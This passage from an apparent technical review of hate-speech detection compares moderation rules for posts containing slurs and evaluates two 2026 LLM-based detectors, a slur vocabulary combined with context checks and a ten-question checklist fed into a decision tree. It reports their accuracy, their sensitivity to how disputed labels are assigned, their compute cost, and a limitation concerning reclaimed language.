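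| Does the post break the rule? | Total ban on the word | Ban with an exception for self-reference | Ban on attacks against protected groups | UN definition, read broadly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A performer applies the slur to themselves | Yes | No | No | Probably not |
| "He called me a [slur] on the bus this morning." | Yes | Yes, unless another exception covers quotation | No | No |
| "Don't be such a [slur]", to a straight friend | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Yes |

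A detector that flags all three posts makes no mistakes under the total ban and at least two under a ban on attacks, even though its representations and slur clusters are the same in both cases. A researcher therefore has to say which rule the detector was supposed to apply before calling a flag a false alarm.

### Combining a slur list with context

If the partial-evidence view is right, a detector should notice slurs and then look for other evidence. Two systems from 2026 do this explicitly.

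Liartis and colleagues built vocabularies of derogatory terms from Wiktionary, with 3,904 entries in English, 1,644 in French and 288 in Greek. Each entry describes the term's offensive and harmless meanings. When software finds a listed term in a text, a language model uses the entry to classify the term as derogatory or not in that context. The prompts include instructions about reclaimed language and about treating quotations as non-hateful. In a separate check, a language model without the vocabulary classifies whether the text attacks people because of their identity. The system flags a text if either check is positive.

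They tested it on 1,600 tweets, each labelled by three annotators who work on hate speech and related problems. The figures below are for the English tweets and were calculated from the published precision and recall. The two models are Claude Sonnet 3.7 and a much smaller open model based on Llama 3.1.

| Model | Check | Caught per 100 hateful tweets | False alarms per 100 hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
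| Claude | Vocabulary | 29 | 2 |
| Claude | No vocabulary | 76 | 6 |
| Claude | Either | 89 | 8 |
| Llama-based | Vocabulary | 36 | 8 |
| Llama-based | No vocabulary | 78 | 12 |
| Llama-based | Either | 82 | 18 |

With Claude, adding the vocabulary caught 13 more hateful tweets and added about two false alarms. With the smaller model, it caught four more and added about six false alarms. A list of slurs seems to help only if the model checking the context is good enough. The vocabulary check also missed about 70% of the hateful tweets when Claude ran it, so slurs are far from necessary for hate speech in this sample. Liartis and colleagues don't report how the vocabulary performs without the context check, so we can't tell how many false alarms the check prevented.

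Their results also show how much the share of correct flags depends on how disputed tweets are labeled. The Claude system's output on English tweets stayed the same, but 92% of its flags were correct with majority labels, 47% when they counted all borderline tweets as harmless, and 98% when they counted them as hateful.

### A checklist of ten questions

Girón and colleagues split the decision into ten yes-or-no questions, which a language model answers separately. One is whether the text contains slurs, epithets or negative stereotypes. Another is whether the writer seriously endorses the message or is quoting, reporting or joking. The rest cover matters such as dehumanisation, threats and calls for exclusion. A decision tree trained on labelled posts turns the ten answers into a verdict.

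The table compares the checklist with ordinary fine-tuning by showing the AUC of several systems trained on HateXplain. The last column averages the results on HateCheck and three other datasets.

| System | HateXplain | HateCheck | Average outside HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.866 | 0.600 | 0.688 |
| Gemma 3 27B, fine-tuned | 0.915 | 0.950 | 0.864 |
| Gemma 3 27B, checklist | 0.837 | 0.922 | 0.883 |
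| Mistral 24B, fine-tuned | 0.924 | 0.524 | 0.658 |
| Mistral 24B, checklist | 0.830 | 0.947 | 0.901 |

Fine-tuned BERT does well on new posts from the dataset it trained on but not much better than guessing on HateCheck. This fits the shortcut view, although the datasets also define hate differently. The checklist loses some accuracy on HateXplain but generalizes much better to other datasets.

Much of that advantage may come from the larger model. Fine-tuned Gemma scores higher on HateCheck than Gemma with the checklist. Mistral's result of 0.524 looks like a failed training run, because the same model scored above 0.95 on HateCheck when fine-tuned on either of two other datasets. Across eight language models and three training sets, the checklist had the higher average on unfamiliar datasets in only eight of 24 comparisons.

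The checklist also usually beat asking the same language model directly whether a text was hate speech. For Mistral 24B on HateXplain, the AUC rose from 0.625 to 0.802. But the checklist prompts included worked examples, and the tree had learned from labelled posts. The direct question used no examples or labelled posts, so the gain may not be due to splitting up the decision.

The trees treat slurs as partial evidence. The slur question was the third most influential, after those on dehumanisation and threats, and the endorsement question was fourth. In one tree, trained on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, a "yes" to the slur question leads to the endorsement question. For a violent song lyric containing slurs, the model answered that the writer wasn't endorsing the message, and the tree classified the lyric as not hateful, with a probability of only 0.51.

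With Mistral 24B, the ten-question checklist took about 1.2 seconds per text on one graphics processor. At that speed, handling Perspective's peak of 500 million requests a day would take roughly 7,000 processors.

In another example from Girón and colleagues, a comment uses the in-group form of the n-word and calls the people it describes dirty. The corpus labels the comment not hateful, but the checklist found a slur, endorsement and dehumanisation, and the tree classified it as hateful. They call the original label a clear mistake and take the case as a sign that their method resists bad labels.

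However, the comment's grammar is typical of African American English. The writer may well be Black and complaining about people they know, in which case the annotators could have been right. None of the ten questions covers the writer's identity or whether the use is reclaimed. If the annotators were right, the checklist will make the same mistake on every comment like this one.
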